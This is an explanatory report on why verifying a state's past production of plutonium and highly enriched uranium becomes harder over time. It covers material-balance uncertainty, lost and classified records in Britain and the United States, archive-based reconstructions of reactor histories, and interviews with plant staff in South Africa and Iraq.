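# How the passage of time erodes the verifiability of past nuclear production

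## What it means to verify past nuclear production

Nuclear weapons need fissile material to sustain their chain reaction. In this report, the term means plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). If a nuclear-armed state agreed to disarm, or to cut its arsenal very deeply, other states would want to know how much of this material it had made and to be able to check the answer. Verifying past production means making that check, often decades after the plants have closed.

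Highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium are both made from natural uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. An enrichment plant, today usually a hall of gas centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235 by separating it from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Uranium counts as HEU at 20 percent uranium-235, but weapon designers usually want more than 90 percent. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, over the next few days, decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, gives a yield of about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so a reactor running at 100 megawatts makes about 100 grams a day. Workers then dissolve the irradiated fuel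 and chemically separate the plutonium, which is called reprocessing.

A moderately sophisticated nuclear weapon could contain as little as 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium or 12 to 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU), according to Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024). *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, gives world stocks of about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. One percent of that weapons HEU is 11 tonnes, enough for more than 700 devices at 15 kilograms each.

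Most of this material is old. The Soviet Union started its first production reactor in June 1948, according to the Russia entry in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* pages, and stopped making HEU for weapons in the late 1980s. Britain stopped making HEU in 1962. The United States ended plutonium production in 1988, China in 1991 and France in 1992. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have continued production, but together they hold little more than 2 of the world's 140 tonnes of weapons plutonium.

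### Correct and complete

A baseline declaration is a state's first full statement of how much material it made, used, lost and still holds. It is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by examining what it lists. If a state declares forty containers of HEU in a vault, they can count the containers, weigh them and measure the enrichment. To find an undeclared container in another building, however, they would have to search the country, and if they found nothing, they might still have looked in the wrong places. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, learned this in Iraq. Until 1991 its inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and they missed a clandestine weapons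 programme. In its current safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) lists detecting undeclared material anywhere in a state as a separate objective from detecting the diversion of declared material, and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

Inspectors can test whether a declaration is complete without searching every building if they can independently determine how much material the state produced. They subtract what the state has since used up and compare the remainder with what it presents to them. A shortfall suggests that material is missing from the declaration.

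South Africa, the best-known case, had a small programme and a cooperative government. It had built and dismantled a small arsenal before it opened its programme to inspection in the early 1990s, and it gave the agency thousands of pages of documents. Even so, Göttsche recounts, the calculation of how much HEU should exist carried an uncertainty of 526 kilograms of uranium-235. By South Africa's account, the gap between expected and measured stock was less than a fifth of that. In 1993 the agency judged the declaration consistent with the plant's history, but it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more. The inspectors stated that all the HEU was accounted for only after several more years and a full remeasurement of the enrichment waste.

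### The material balance

Thomas Wood and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, set the subtraction out formally. In the notation used here, the balance in Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, is:

W = P − T − L − U

W is the material available for weapons, and P is all the material the state ever produced. T is what it consumed in weapon tests, L is what it lost, mostly to waste, and U is what it used for non-weapon purposes, such as making naval fuel or diluting HEU into ordinary reactor fuel.

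Nobody knows any of these quantities exactly, so each comes with an error. Statisticians track such errors through the variance, the square of the standard error. If the four errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one has no bearing on the others, the variances add up even though the quantities themselves subtract:

Var(W) = Var(P) + Var(T) + Var(L) + Var(U)

The simple sum assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption for some programmes. The full formula includes a covariance for every pair of terms, which measures how far their errors move together. For example, if a plant's accountants estimated waste as a fixed share of output, overestimating production would lead them to overestimate losses too. The two errors would partly cancel, and the simple sum would overstate the error in W. If the same faulty instrument caused errors in two removal terms, those errors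 would add together, and the simple sum would understate the error in W.

In an invented example of the simple formula, a state made 150 ± 8 tonnes of plutonium, used 5 ± 1 in tests, lost 5 ± 2 to waste and moved 40 ± 1 to non-weapon use, which leaves 100 tonnes. The variance is 64 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 70, and its square root, the standard error, is about 8.4 tonnes. Uncertainty about production accounts for 64 of the 70. Establishing the tests, losses and non-weapon use perfectly would therefore reduce the error only to 8 tonnes, while halving the production error alone would reduce it to 4.7.

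If the state disarms by burning 90 of its 100 tonnes of fissile material in reactors over thirty years, and inspectors measure every batch without error, the estimated stock falls to 10 tonnes. The uncertainty is still 8.4 tonnes, enough for about 2,100 weapons at 4 kilograms each, but it has risen from about 8 percent of the stock to 84 percent. Only better evidence about production can reduce it, because it comes from the estimate of how much material the state originally had, not from the measurements of what was removed.

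Wood and colleagues ran the same kind of projection for Russia, assuming that it disposed of all its weapons plutonium by 2050. With present knowledge, the stock could actually have reached zero at any time within a period of more than a decade. Estimates from the graphite of the production reactors would narrow that period to about three years.

The smaller terms can still matter. The United States once estimated that it had lost 3.4 tonnes of plutonium to waste, but later raised the figure to 12.7 tonnes, more than a tenth of all the plutonium it had made. Of the increase, 3.7 tonnes was material it already knew about but had not classed as waste. Göttsche also points out that a state could report its production honestly and hide weapons material by exaggerating its losses.

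Production uncertainty, the margin of error on P, is different from the inventory difference, which is the gap between the amount that should exist according to the books and the amount measured. In 2009 the United States held 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its books implied. That figure combines errors in production, losses and present stocks, which can offset one another, so it does not measure the uncertainty in American production. A state that left 5 tonnes out of its production books and hid the same 5 tonnes in a tunnel could report an inventory difference of zero. A large difference does not necessarily mean that any metal is missing, and it is unclear whether the American 2.4 tonnes ever existed. Wood and colleagues therefore hold that the inventory difference is generally meaningful only where the production estimate is already accurate.

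### How much is unknown

Only two nuclear-armed states, the United States and the United Kingdom, have publicly declared their military stocks along with some production history. For the others there are outside estimates, and most of the uncertainty concerns Russia. Wood and colleagues use figures of 737 ± 120 tonnes for Russian HEU and 128 ± 8 tonnes for Russian weapon-grade plutonium. The 120-tonne uncertainty in HEU is larger than the combined HEU production of every country other than Russia and the United States, and is equivalent to 8,000 weapons at 15 kilograms each.

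That error is also a real case in which one term dominates the rest. Pavel Podvig, who made the estimate, worked from separative work (SWU), which measures how much enrichment effort a plant has performed. He put the cumulative total at 400 million SWU, give or take 5 percent, and that 5 percent amounts to about 100 tonnes of HEU. Uncertainty about how much of the effort went into civilian fuel and other low-enriched products raises the error to 110 tonnes. The uranium-235 left in the tails, the depleted uranium that remains after enrichment, adds an error of 40 tonnes, but the total rises only to about 120 because it is the squares of independent errors that add. Perfect measurements of the uranium-235 in the tails would therefore reduce the total error by only 7 to 10 tonnes.

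An appendix to the yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives newer estimates from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The table lists them beside the earlier estimates, all in tonnes. The 2026 columns include only material in weapons or available for them.

| State | HEU, 2014 paper | HEU, 2026 appendix | Plutonium, 2014 paper | Plutonium, 2026 appendix |
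|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 737 ± 120 | 672 ± 120 | 128 ± 8 | 88 ± 8 |
| France | 26 ± 6 | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1.8 | 6 ± 1.0 |
| China | 16 ± 4 | 14 ± 3 | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |

The Russian plutonium figure fell by 40 tonnes, but its uncertainty stayed the same. The 40 tonnes match two entries that the appendix lists as not directly available for weapons: 25 tonnes that Russia pledged not to use for military purposes and 15 tonnes that an agreement with the United States bars from weapons. (Russia may have renounced the pledge on the 25 tonnes with a law of October 2025, in which case they would count in the balance again.) The uncertainty in Russia's HEU stock also stayed the same as the stock shrank. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU into reactor fuel for American power stations, finishing in 2013. That uncertainty, 120 tonnes, is about a tenth of the estimated 1,250 tonnes produced but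 is now 18 percent of what remains.

The margins of error may themselves be unreliable. The estimate of China's plutonium rose by more than twice its old margin of error over a period when, according to these same estimates, China was making none for weapons. For France, the appendix cites a 2014 analysis suggesting that the military HEU stock could be only 6 to 10 tonnes instead of 25, because the Pierrelatte enrichment plant may have been smaller and run for less time than outsiders had assumed.

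### Nuclear archaeology

In 1993 Steve Fetter, then at the University of Maryland, asked how anyone would know that a state had not kept back enough material for a dozen bombs "just in case". At the time, the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their warheads from some 50,000 to fewer than 10,000, and inspectors in North Korea were examining a plutonium declaration that Western analysts did not believe.

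Inspectors would first ask for a full production history, check it against the original operating logs, and then compare both with records from elsewhere in the system, such as uranium purchases, fuel fabrication and electricity use. Fetter expected most states to declare in good faith and most records to support their declarations. But people who knew a plant intimately could forge a consistent history for it. They could record that a reactor had never been refuelled, and hide the spent fuel and the plutonium from it. They could also record an enrichment plant's HEU output as a larger amount of low-enriched uranium, which would have required the same feed and the same separative work. Touring the buildings would not show which history was true, because the same plant could have operated in many different ways.

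Fetter proposed two physical traces that could show how a plant had run: long-lived radioactive atoms that neutrons create in the permanent parts of a reactor core, and the proportions of uranium isotopes in the tails of an enrichment plant. He called the field nuclear archaeology, a term that now covers methods for working out past production from physical traces and documents, as independently as possible of the state's own statement. Twenty years later, Wood and colleagues reported that the reactor method was relatively mature for graphite reactors, but that methods for HEU, where the uncertainty is much greater, had barely been used outside the laboratory. Göttsche argues for combining measurements, waste samples and records, so that a forger would have to make a false history agree with all of them.

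Time matters because evidence of how much nuclear material a state made can vanish within decades, while the material itself lasts far longer. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years. The fraction left after t years is 2^(−t/24,100), or 99.7 percent after a century, so a hidden stock of 100 tonnes would lose about 0.3 tonnes. The same weight of uranium-235, with a half-life of 704 million years, would lose about ten grams. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) urged early declarations, while more physical evidence remains to examine. The evidence consists of production records, staff memories, shut-down plants, waste and the material itself, and each changes differently over time.

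## How production records are lost

A state's own production records are the most direct evidence of how much plutonium and HEU it made, but they are easy to lose. Staff throw some away, and governments keep others secret. Even when records survive, it is often hard to calculate from them how much material the state made.

### From a logbook to a quantity of plutonium

The most important records are reactor power logs, fuel movement records, ledgers of shipments and receipts, and lists of material discarded as waste.

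A power log gives the energy a reactor released. In a reactor fuelled with natural uranium, plutonium builds up almost in proportion to burnup, the energy released per tonne of fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials used this relation to estimate how much plutonium North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon made between February 2003 and April 2005. The reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium and makes about 0.89 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. The panel had no logs, so it assumed that the reactor ran at 20 to 25 megawatts for 70 to 80 percent of the time, which gives a burnup of 220 to 320 megawatt-days per tonne:

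50 t × 220 MWd/t × 0.89 g/MWd ≈ 9.8 kg

50 t × 320 MWd/t × 0.89 g/MWd ≈ 14.2 kg

The two results differ by more than 4 kilograms, about enough for one weapon. The whole difference comes from not knowing at what power and how often the reactor ran, which a power log records.

Fuel records show when each load went into the reactor and when it came out. The plutonium in fuel that comes out early is nearly pure plutonium-239, which weapon designers prefer, while fuel that stays in longer builds up heavier plutonium isotopes. If analysts know the state of the core after one refuelling and the energy released before the next, they can calculate the amount and grade of plutonium in each fuel assembly at the end of that period.

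Ledgers provide a second way to calculate total plutonium production. Each time plutonium moves from a reprocessing plant to a weapons plant, the sender should record a shipment and the recipient a receipt. Adding up the shipments gives the amount of plutonium separated. This should be 1 or 2 percent less than the amount calculated from reactor power, because reprocessing typically loses that much. If the gap is much larger, one set of records is probably wrong or incomplete. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), the comparable figure is the amount withdrawn from the enrichment plant.

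Waste records are necessary because material that leaves a plant in a drum of rubbish looks the same in the accounts as material that has gone missing. Accountants at American sites used this balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded discards − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Material accounts recorded a reactor's plutonium production as a receipt. If the last term in the material balance equation is small and the other entries are reliable, the equation can be solved for production. An error in any entry will distort the answer.

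### Britain's missing and ambiguous files

The British government has twice tried to account for its military stocks using its own files, to which it had full access. The second attempt, the Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), describes the destruction of a considerable number of records from the programme's early years as a major problem, in a passage that the International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes.

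The surviving records also had gaps. Some did not distinguish newly made HEU from recycled HEU, so a reviewer could count the same metal twice. Some early ones did not mention waste. Others lacked units, appeared to contain rounded figures, or gave no enrichment value. For example, a slip might record a delivery of "100" of HEU. The delivery would contain 93 kilograms of uranium-235 if the clerk meant kilograms at 93 percent enrichment, but only 9 kilograms if the clerk meant pounds at 20 percent. The British reviewers worked out the likely units. Where enrichment values were missing, they used averages or relied on knowledge of the process to satisfy themselves that the material was HEU. These may well have been good judgements, but a foreign inspector could not easily check them.

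The first review, the UK government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), covered only plutonium moving in and out of Aldermaston, the site where Britain makes the fissile parts of its warheads. The reviewers did not try to follow plutonium from the reactors through reprocessing. Nobody had ever had to compile the records of those steps in one place, and the reviewers could not tell without an exhaustive search whether all of them still existed. Even a complete set would not have been detailed enough to trace the material through the reprocessing plant.

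Sellafield, which supplied most of the plutonium, had kept good annual accounts throughout, but the original documents for its early transfers had been destroyed. The accounts show how much plutonium left the site, though reviewers can no longer check those amounts against the original documents. Early documents for transfers from other sites were incomplete or unavailable, and the records do not identify the sender of 0.37 tonnes of plutonium that arrived at Aldermaston.

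According to the records, Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes of plutonium by March 1999 and 13.61 tonnes had left, so 3.22 tonnes should have remained. The audited stock was 3.51 tonnes. The extra 0.29 tonnes would be enough for about 70 weapons at 4 kilograms each. The reviewers considered this a reasonable result for a programme that was half a century old. They had very high confidence in the records of the 1980s and 1990s, but less in older ones, especially those from before the mid-1960s.

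In *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a Ministry of Defence summary published alongside the review, the government said it did not believe that any nuclear-armed state would ever be able to account for all its fissile material with absolute accuracy. The reviewers also could not determine whether any British civil plutonium sent to the United States before 1964 had ended up in American weapons. They thought it very unlikely, but the records that could have ruled it out did not exist.

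People can also misread a legible record. In the 1990s the UK Atomic Energy Authority published a study of a waste shaft at Dounreay, its research site in northern Scotland, which gave the impression that 170 kilograms of uranium-235 had disappeared between 1965 and 1968. The government told Parliament that the 30-year-old records had been misinterpreted because accountants in the 1960s used their terms differently (Hansard, 1999). A government review found no evidence that any highly enriched uranium had been lost.

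Changes in accounting practice also make it hard to compare periods. A member of Parliament asked how much HEU and plutonium had been unaccounted for at British sites in each five-year period since 1960. The minister answered that British accountants had introduced "material unaccounted for" as a category only in April 1970, and that no comparable figures existed for earlier years (Hansard 1981).

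### The American ledgers

The United States has published much more than Britain, including its production of both materials by year and site. In the early 1940s its plants kept detailed records by hand, but these differed widely from plant to plant. The first standard policies date from 1948. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, required double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transfer appears in two accounts. Commission staff compiled the national record in handwritten ledgers from the sites' reports until an automated system took over in 1965. The system began to collect individual transactions in 1967 and to process them daily in 1971.

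The Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, which covers 1945 to 1996, is the main account of the American uranium stock. Tracking highly enriched uranium (HEU) typically involved hundreds of thousands of transactions a year, and many of those records now exist only as summaries, especially the ones from before 1969. As a result, some sites no longer had detailed records that separated low-enriched uranium from HEU, and some historical summaries gave only a total for enriched uranium. The department calls this a major difficulty. A tonne in such a total could be ordinary reactor fuel or enough HEU for more than 60 weapons.

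Relying on summaries led to a large public error. In June 1994 the department announced that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, a figure it later corrected to 1,045 tonnes. The government had volunteered the first figure, which covered its own plants, but had left out 51 tonnes, enough for 3,400 weapons at 15 kilograms each.

The Department of Energy explained that the staff who prepared the 1994 figure had used whatever reports were readily available. They did not have time to study the production reports, check them against site accounts or examine operating records, and they did not allow for fifty years of changes in definitions. They also left out three blocks of production:

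- everything from the wartime electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made 1.4 tonnes;
- HEU below 90 percent enrichment from Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant between 1945 and 1954, which the department's yearly tables put at about 6.5 tonnes;
- HEU from the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, after July 1991, which according to the same tables cannot have been more than about 3.7 tonnes.

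Together these come to less than 12 tonnes, so the other 39 or more must have come from gaps in the summary reports and from the changes in definitions. The department thought the most important failing was that nobody had drawn up a material balance in 1994, because one would have exposed the omissions.

The correction was possible because enough of the underlying records survived. Staff visited sites to examine original documents and compared the national summaries with local ledgers and transfer journals. They also recalculated how much material the country had used in its 1,054 nuclear tests and two wartime explosions, and checked the results against the summaries. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, even the oldest figures, from the 1940s to the early 1960s, were generally easy to confirm, because few sites handled the material and there was no commercial nuclear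 industry.

For plutonium, the original entry was often wrong. The 1994 inventory difference was 2.8 tonnes, and the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals* traces 68 percent of it to the period before the late 1960s. In that period, both the calculations that predicted how much plutonium a reactor would make and the instruments that measured it were less accurate.

The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) gives an example from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads. The plant recorded discarding 332.5 kilograms of plutonium between 1954 and 1970 in waste that went to a burial site in Idaho. Decades later, staff at the two sites recalculated the total as 1,101.2 kilograms. The figure for 1963 rose from 8.6 to 101.8 kilograms, while the figure for 1968 fell from 68.1 to 25.5. The original figures were wrong mainly because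 instruments in the 1950s and 1960s could not measure the contents of waste containers well, so even perfectly preserved records would have been inaccurate.

### Classified records

Outsiders cannot check a classified record, though the government that holds it can still use it. The American HEU history was secret for years. In a letter to the researcher who had requested the draft, the Department of Energy (2006) said it had decided in January 2005 to withhold the whole document, and that its own appeals office partly overruled the decision that March. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes the delay in releasing it to apparent security concerns. The released text still leaves the total amount of HEU sent to Britain blank.

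Governments can also withdraw files they have already opened to the public. Declassified UK, an investigative news outlet, reports that the Ministry of Defence reviewed 100,000 files on radioactive material and had returned about 67,000 of them to the public by 2021. One file, on depleted uranium ammunition, had been open for three years when the ministry reclassified it in 2018. The ministry's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2021) said that some files on the nuclear weapons programme would stay out of general access until officials had assessed them. That assessment was still under way in October 2025. According to The National Archives, British law does not require a department to give a reason for recalling its own documents.

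Secrecy can have a legitimate purpose. In its 2000 summary, the Ministry of Defence argued that technical information about the early years would especially help a state trying to build a simple weapon, and that Britain's treaty obligations required care in releasing it. But those are also the years for which the surviving records are weakest and outside checking would be most useful.

### Reconstructing one week at JEEP II

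The British and American reviews worked mainly from accounts of material. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) instead tested how well a reactor's history can be reconstructed from its operating records, using JEEP II, a 2-megawatt civilian research reactor that ran at Kjeller in Norway from 1966 to 2018. This was a relatively easy case because the design of the reactor and its fuel never changed, the records were in a secure archive on site, and an experienced member of staff helped to interpret them.

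Norway had no rule about how long operators must keep such records. When the researchers examined the archive in July 2021, they found every handwritten logbook and all the digital records. The logbooks had entries for each startup and shutdown and readings at least once an hour. From the early 2000s, digital recorders had gradually replaced strip-chart recorders, which drew sensor readings as continuous lines on rolls of paper.

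Most of the paper rolls were gone. The recorders had used about 700 metres of paper in a typical year, so nearly 30 kilometres was missing from 1966 to 2007. About 75 rolls remained, covering 2008 to 2013, on shelves labelled "discard after 5 years" in Norwegian. By 2021 even the newest rolls were past that limit and survived only because nobody had followed the instruction. The operators had apparently regarded the rolls as the least useful part of the archive because the logbooks recorded the same data. The ink on strip charts can also fade, as it had on some of these rolls.

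The researchers picked a week more or less at random, from January 31 to February 6, 2010, when some sensors were still recording on paper and others digitally. They wanted to know when the reactor had been running, and they had two independent measurements of its power:

- **Temperature, on paper.** Water carries heat out of the core. At a constant flow rate, the difference between the water's temperature on leaving and entering the core is proportional to the reactor's power. At full power the difference was 6.15°C.
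- **Radiation, in digital files.** Ionisation chambers around the reactor tank produce an electric current that rises with the rate of fission. The recorder saved a reading every 20 seconds, or 30,240 readings per channel per week.

Both records for February 6 showed six shutdowns. Shutdowns were routine at JEEP II and typically lasted between 40 minutes and three hours. The researchers calculated a capacity factor (the energy released as a share of what continuous full power would have released) of 67.1 percent for the day and 66.9 percent for the week. The weekly figure is equivalent to 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days.

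A production reactor that released the same energy would have made about 9 grams of plutonium, by Fetter's rule of thumb of one gram per megawatt-day. Without the logs, an analyst could say only that a 2-megawatt reactor cannot make more than about 14 grams in a week. To hide an extra day of operation, a forger would have to alter the paper chart, the digital file and the hourly entries in the logbook so that they all still agreed.

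This is good evidence that operating records can support a production estimate, but it covers one week of a 52-year history. The researchers also chose that week from the few years for which both paper charts and digital files exist. For most of the reactor's life only the logbooks remain, and they are a much weaker check against deliberate falsification because the same operator wrote down the readings of both instruments.

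Digital files are easy to store but also easy to corrupt, so somebody has to keep checking that they are intact and readable. Paper can last for decades without much attention, but people throw it out because it takes up space. The equipment that produced the data may also disappear when workers dismantle the plant. Reistad and colleagues recommend scanning the paper, storing the originals in a controlled climate, keeping the files in a certified digital archive, and publishing hashes, which are short codes that would reveal any later change to the files. They found no systematic effort anywhere to preserve nuclear facilities' records to the standard that nuclear archaeology would need.

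### The Karlsruhe archives

A German project has studied a programme closer to a weapons complex, the former nuclear research programme at Karlsruhe. Kretzschmar and Göttsche (2023) describe in *Reconstructing nuclear histories* how they gained access to its archives. The programme had a pilot reprocessing plant and two reactors, FR-II and MZFR, which ran between 1961 and 1984. It was entirely civilian, but its reactors used heavy water to slow their neutrons, as do the plutonium production reactors of several nuclear-armed states. The project set out to learn how to handle a very large archive, deal with gaps in it, and combine documents with physical measurements.

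*Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives* (Göttsche, 2024) compares records of the reactors' operating history with records of radioactivity measurements from their decommissioning. The radioactivity that neutrons leave in a reactor's permanent parts depends on how the reactor ran. If an operator had omitted a year of operation from the log, the measurements could be higher than the logged operation would produce.

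This gives inspectors a way to test an operating history even after the reactor is gone, if someone measured its parts and kept the results. The test still depends partly on the state, because the measurements also come from the state's archive. But a forger would have to anticipate the comparison and get the physics right.

### Forged records and "lost" ones

Inspectors who suspected that a logbook was forged could ask forensic document examiners to look at it. The date of the entries would matter more than their author, but paper is hard to date directly over a few decades. Examiners can check whether a plant used the same paper stock for long periods, but a careful forger might have found unused old paper.

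Ink is more promising, as Reistad and colleagues explain. Some dyes, pigments and solvents were sold only in certain years, so an entry dated 1965 cannot be genuine if its ink contains a compound first sold in the 1980s. Ink also degrades after it dries, and examiners can measure how much. The rate depends heavily on storage conditions, so the method works best for comparing pages that have been stored together. It could show that one page in a logbook is newer than the pages around it more easily than it could date the whole book.

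Examiners can also view a page under light ranging from infrared to ultraviolet, which can reveal alterations or a second type of ink. A pen leaves faint impressions on the sheets underneath, and special equipment can detect these up to seven layers down and in documents up to 60 years old. This helps establish the order in which the pages were written. A forger who replaced one page would have to reproduce the impressions from the pages above it. For strip charts, examiners could check whether a recorder of the right period drew the lines.

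All this would take considerable effort, probably by a trusted independent organisation, and might not settle the matter. The researchers expect that if reasonable doubts about the records persisted, inspectors would rely less on documents and turn to physical samples from the plant.

They also point out in a footnote that a state with something to hide might not bother to forge records, since it could simply say they were lost or destroyed. This may be the most serious weakness of documents as evidence, because examiners can test a forged logbook but have very little to test when the records are missing. Honest losses also make the excuse more believable. Britain destroyed many of its early records, and a Norwegian research institute labelled its charts for disposal after five years, so inspectors could hardly treat a gap as proof of cheating.

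Experts often assume that weapons plants kept worse records than civilian ones, but Reistad and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this. The operating records of many American plutonium production reactors, and perhaps all of them, reportedly still exist. In May 2008 even North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records from its reactor and reprocessing plant, going back to 1986. If other military programmes turned out to have kept their records, a state that claimed to have none would be harder to believe, especially if the gap covered its years of highest production. To check the claim, inspectors would need to interview the people who had run the plants or examine what was left of the plants.

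## What is lost when the staff retire

People who ran a plant know things about its records that nobody wrote down, because everyone who read the records at the time knew them too. They remember what an abbreviation stood for, which instrument read high, which losses went unlogged, and where the night shift ignored the written procedure. Such unwritten know-how is usually called tacit knowledge. Some of it, like a machinist's feel for a good part, is hard to put into words, but the staff could have written down much of what inspectors need in a few lines.

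Reistad and colleagues write that without an experienced employee's help, it would have been difficult to understand the significance of certain entries in the records of Norway's JEEP II reactor and draw conclusions from them. JEEP II was an easy case, and they examined its archive less than three years after it shut down. A production reactor whose operators had changed the fuel, the power level and the layout of the log over several decades would probably need much more explaining.

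An invented example shows how much can depend on a missing explanation. A reactor's logbook gives its output for one year as 30,000 megawatt-days, and beside the total a clerk has written "flow corr. 10%". The note must concern the meter that measured the flow of cooling water, from which the operators calculated power. By the rule of thumb of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, it could mean any of these:

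- The clerk had already corrected the total, so the reactor made about 30 kilograms.
- The meter read 10 percent high and the total still needs correcting. The true output was 30,000 / 1.1 ≈ 27,300 megawatt-days, or 27.3 kilograms.
- The meter read 10 percent low and the total still needs correcting. The true output was 30,000 / 0.9 ≈ 33,300 megawatt-days, or 33.3 kilograms.

The highest and lowest answers differ by 6 kilograms, more than enough for one weapon. A retired shift supervisor could explain in a sentence what the note meant. If nobody can, and the same note appears every year for twenty years, the range grows to 120 kilograms, enough for 30 weapons at 4 kilograms each. A reader who misunderstood the note would make the same mistake every year, so the errors would add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

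### Fogbank

The best-known case of a weapons programme losing its staff's knowledge is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge and later dismantled the production facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

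The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. The agency moved money from the pilot work to other warheads, and it shelved the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In March 2007 it found that it could not produce a usable batch. Despite an emergency effort called "Code Blue", the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

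GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. It blamed the agency for not carrying out its own plan, so lost knowledge was not the only cause of the extra cost. The agency, which was by then making Fogbank successfully, denied ever losing the recipe. But it conceded that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to rebuild production, in answers to common questions reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009).

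The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, describes what went wrong. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant's material was purer than the old plant's and lacked an impurity that the warhead depended on, so they had to change the process to put it back. If the old records had listed the impurity as a requirement, the new process would presumably have kept it. The original workers may not have known that it mattered either, so asking them might not have helped.

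Fogbank is only a partial analogy, because the agency had forgotten how to make something, whereas inspectors want to know how much a state made. Plants usually record quantities more carefully than technique, so retirements should do less damage to a production history than to know-how. But a lost production history is harder to recover, because engineers can make trial batches until one works, while inspectors cannot rerun a reactor's 1963 operations to find out what a note in its logbook meant.

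### Asking the staff in South Africa

South Africa stopped making HEU in November 1989, and IAEA inspectors arrived two years later. The people who had run the plants were still available, and their government wanted them to cooperate.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance at the pilot enrichment plant, which had made the HEU. The Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that owned the plant, explained that managers had measured the enriched product properly but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, a major part of the balance, because they put a low financial value on it. It said they had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain condensers, which made their stocktaking less accurate. A yearly stock figure in a ledger would not show that some of the material had still been inside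 the equipment.

In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's video *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an inspector who worked on the problem recalls that the operators had hauled the depleted uranium away. The inspectors had to rely on the plant's operating records instead, and over the following year they went through particular periods of operation and shutdown with the corporation's officials. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), these consultations and the records substantially reduced the discrepancy. The corporation also provided technical reports on effects, such as chemical losses, that were specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials and that an outsider might not have known to ask about.

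It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from talking to people. Olli Heinonen, in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, attributes the agreement on HEU to including previously unreported material from the weapons programme. South Africa had also prepared unusually well. Seven employees spent four years on its initial report to the agency, according to VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2015), an account of a panel discussion in Vienna.

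Even these witnesses could not say how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the weapons programme, because nobody had recorded the amounts. The staff told inspectors that they had thought of the material as ordinary metal, with little nuclear significance or financial value. This is believable, since the enrichment plant had treated its depleted uranium in much the same way.

### Asking the staff in Iraq

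After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to question anyone they chose in Iraq, but they got much less from this than from the voluntary arrangement in South Africa. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in both investigations, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that Iraq refused to give complete and truthful answers to most technical questions, especially before 1995. The inspectors' early breakthrough came from two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons programme, which they found when they raided office buildings in September 1991.

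Iraqi officials also made readable records ambiguous. The inspectors' maps identified buildings by arbitrary numbers that American analysts had assigned, and the Iraqis used these numbers in their answers. When documents with Iraq's own building numbers turned up, the officials refused to say which number matched which. The inspectors worked hard to reconcile the two systems, but often failed.

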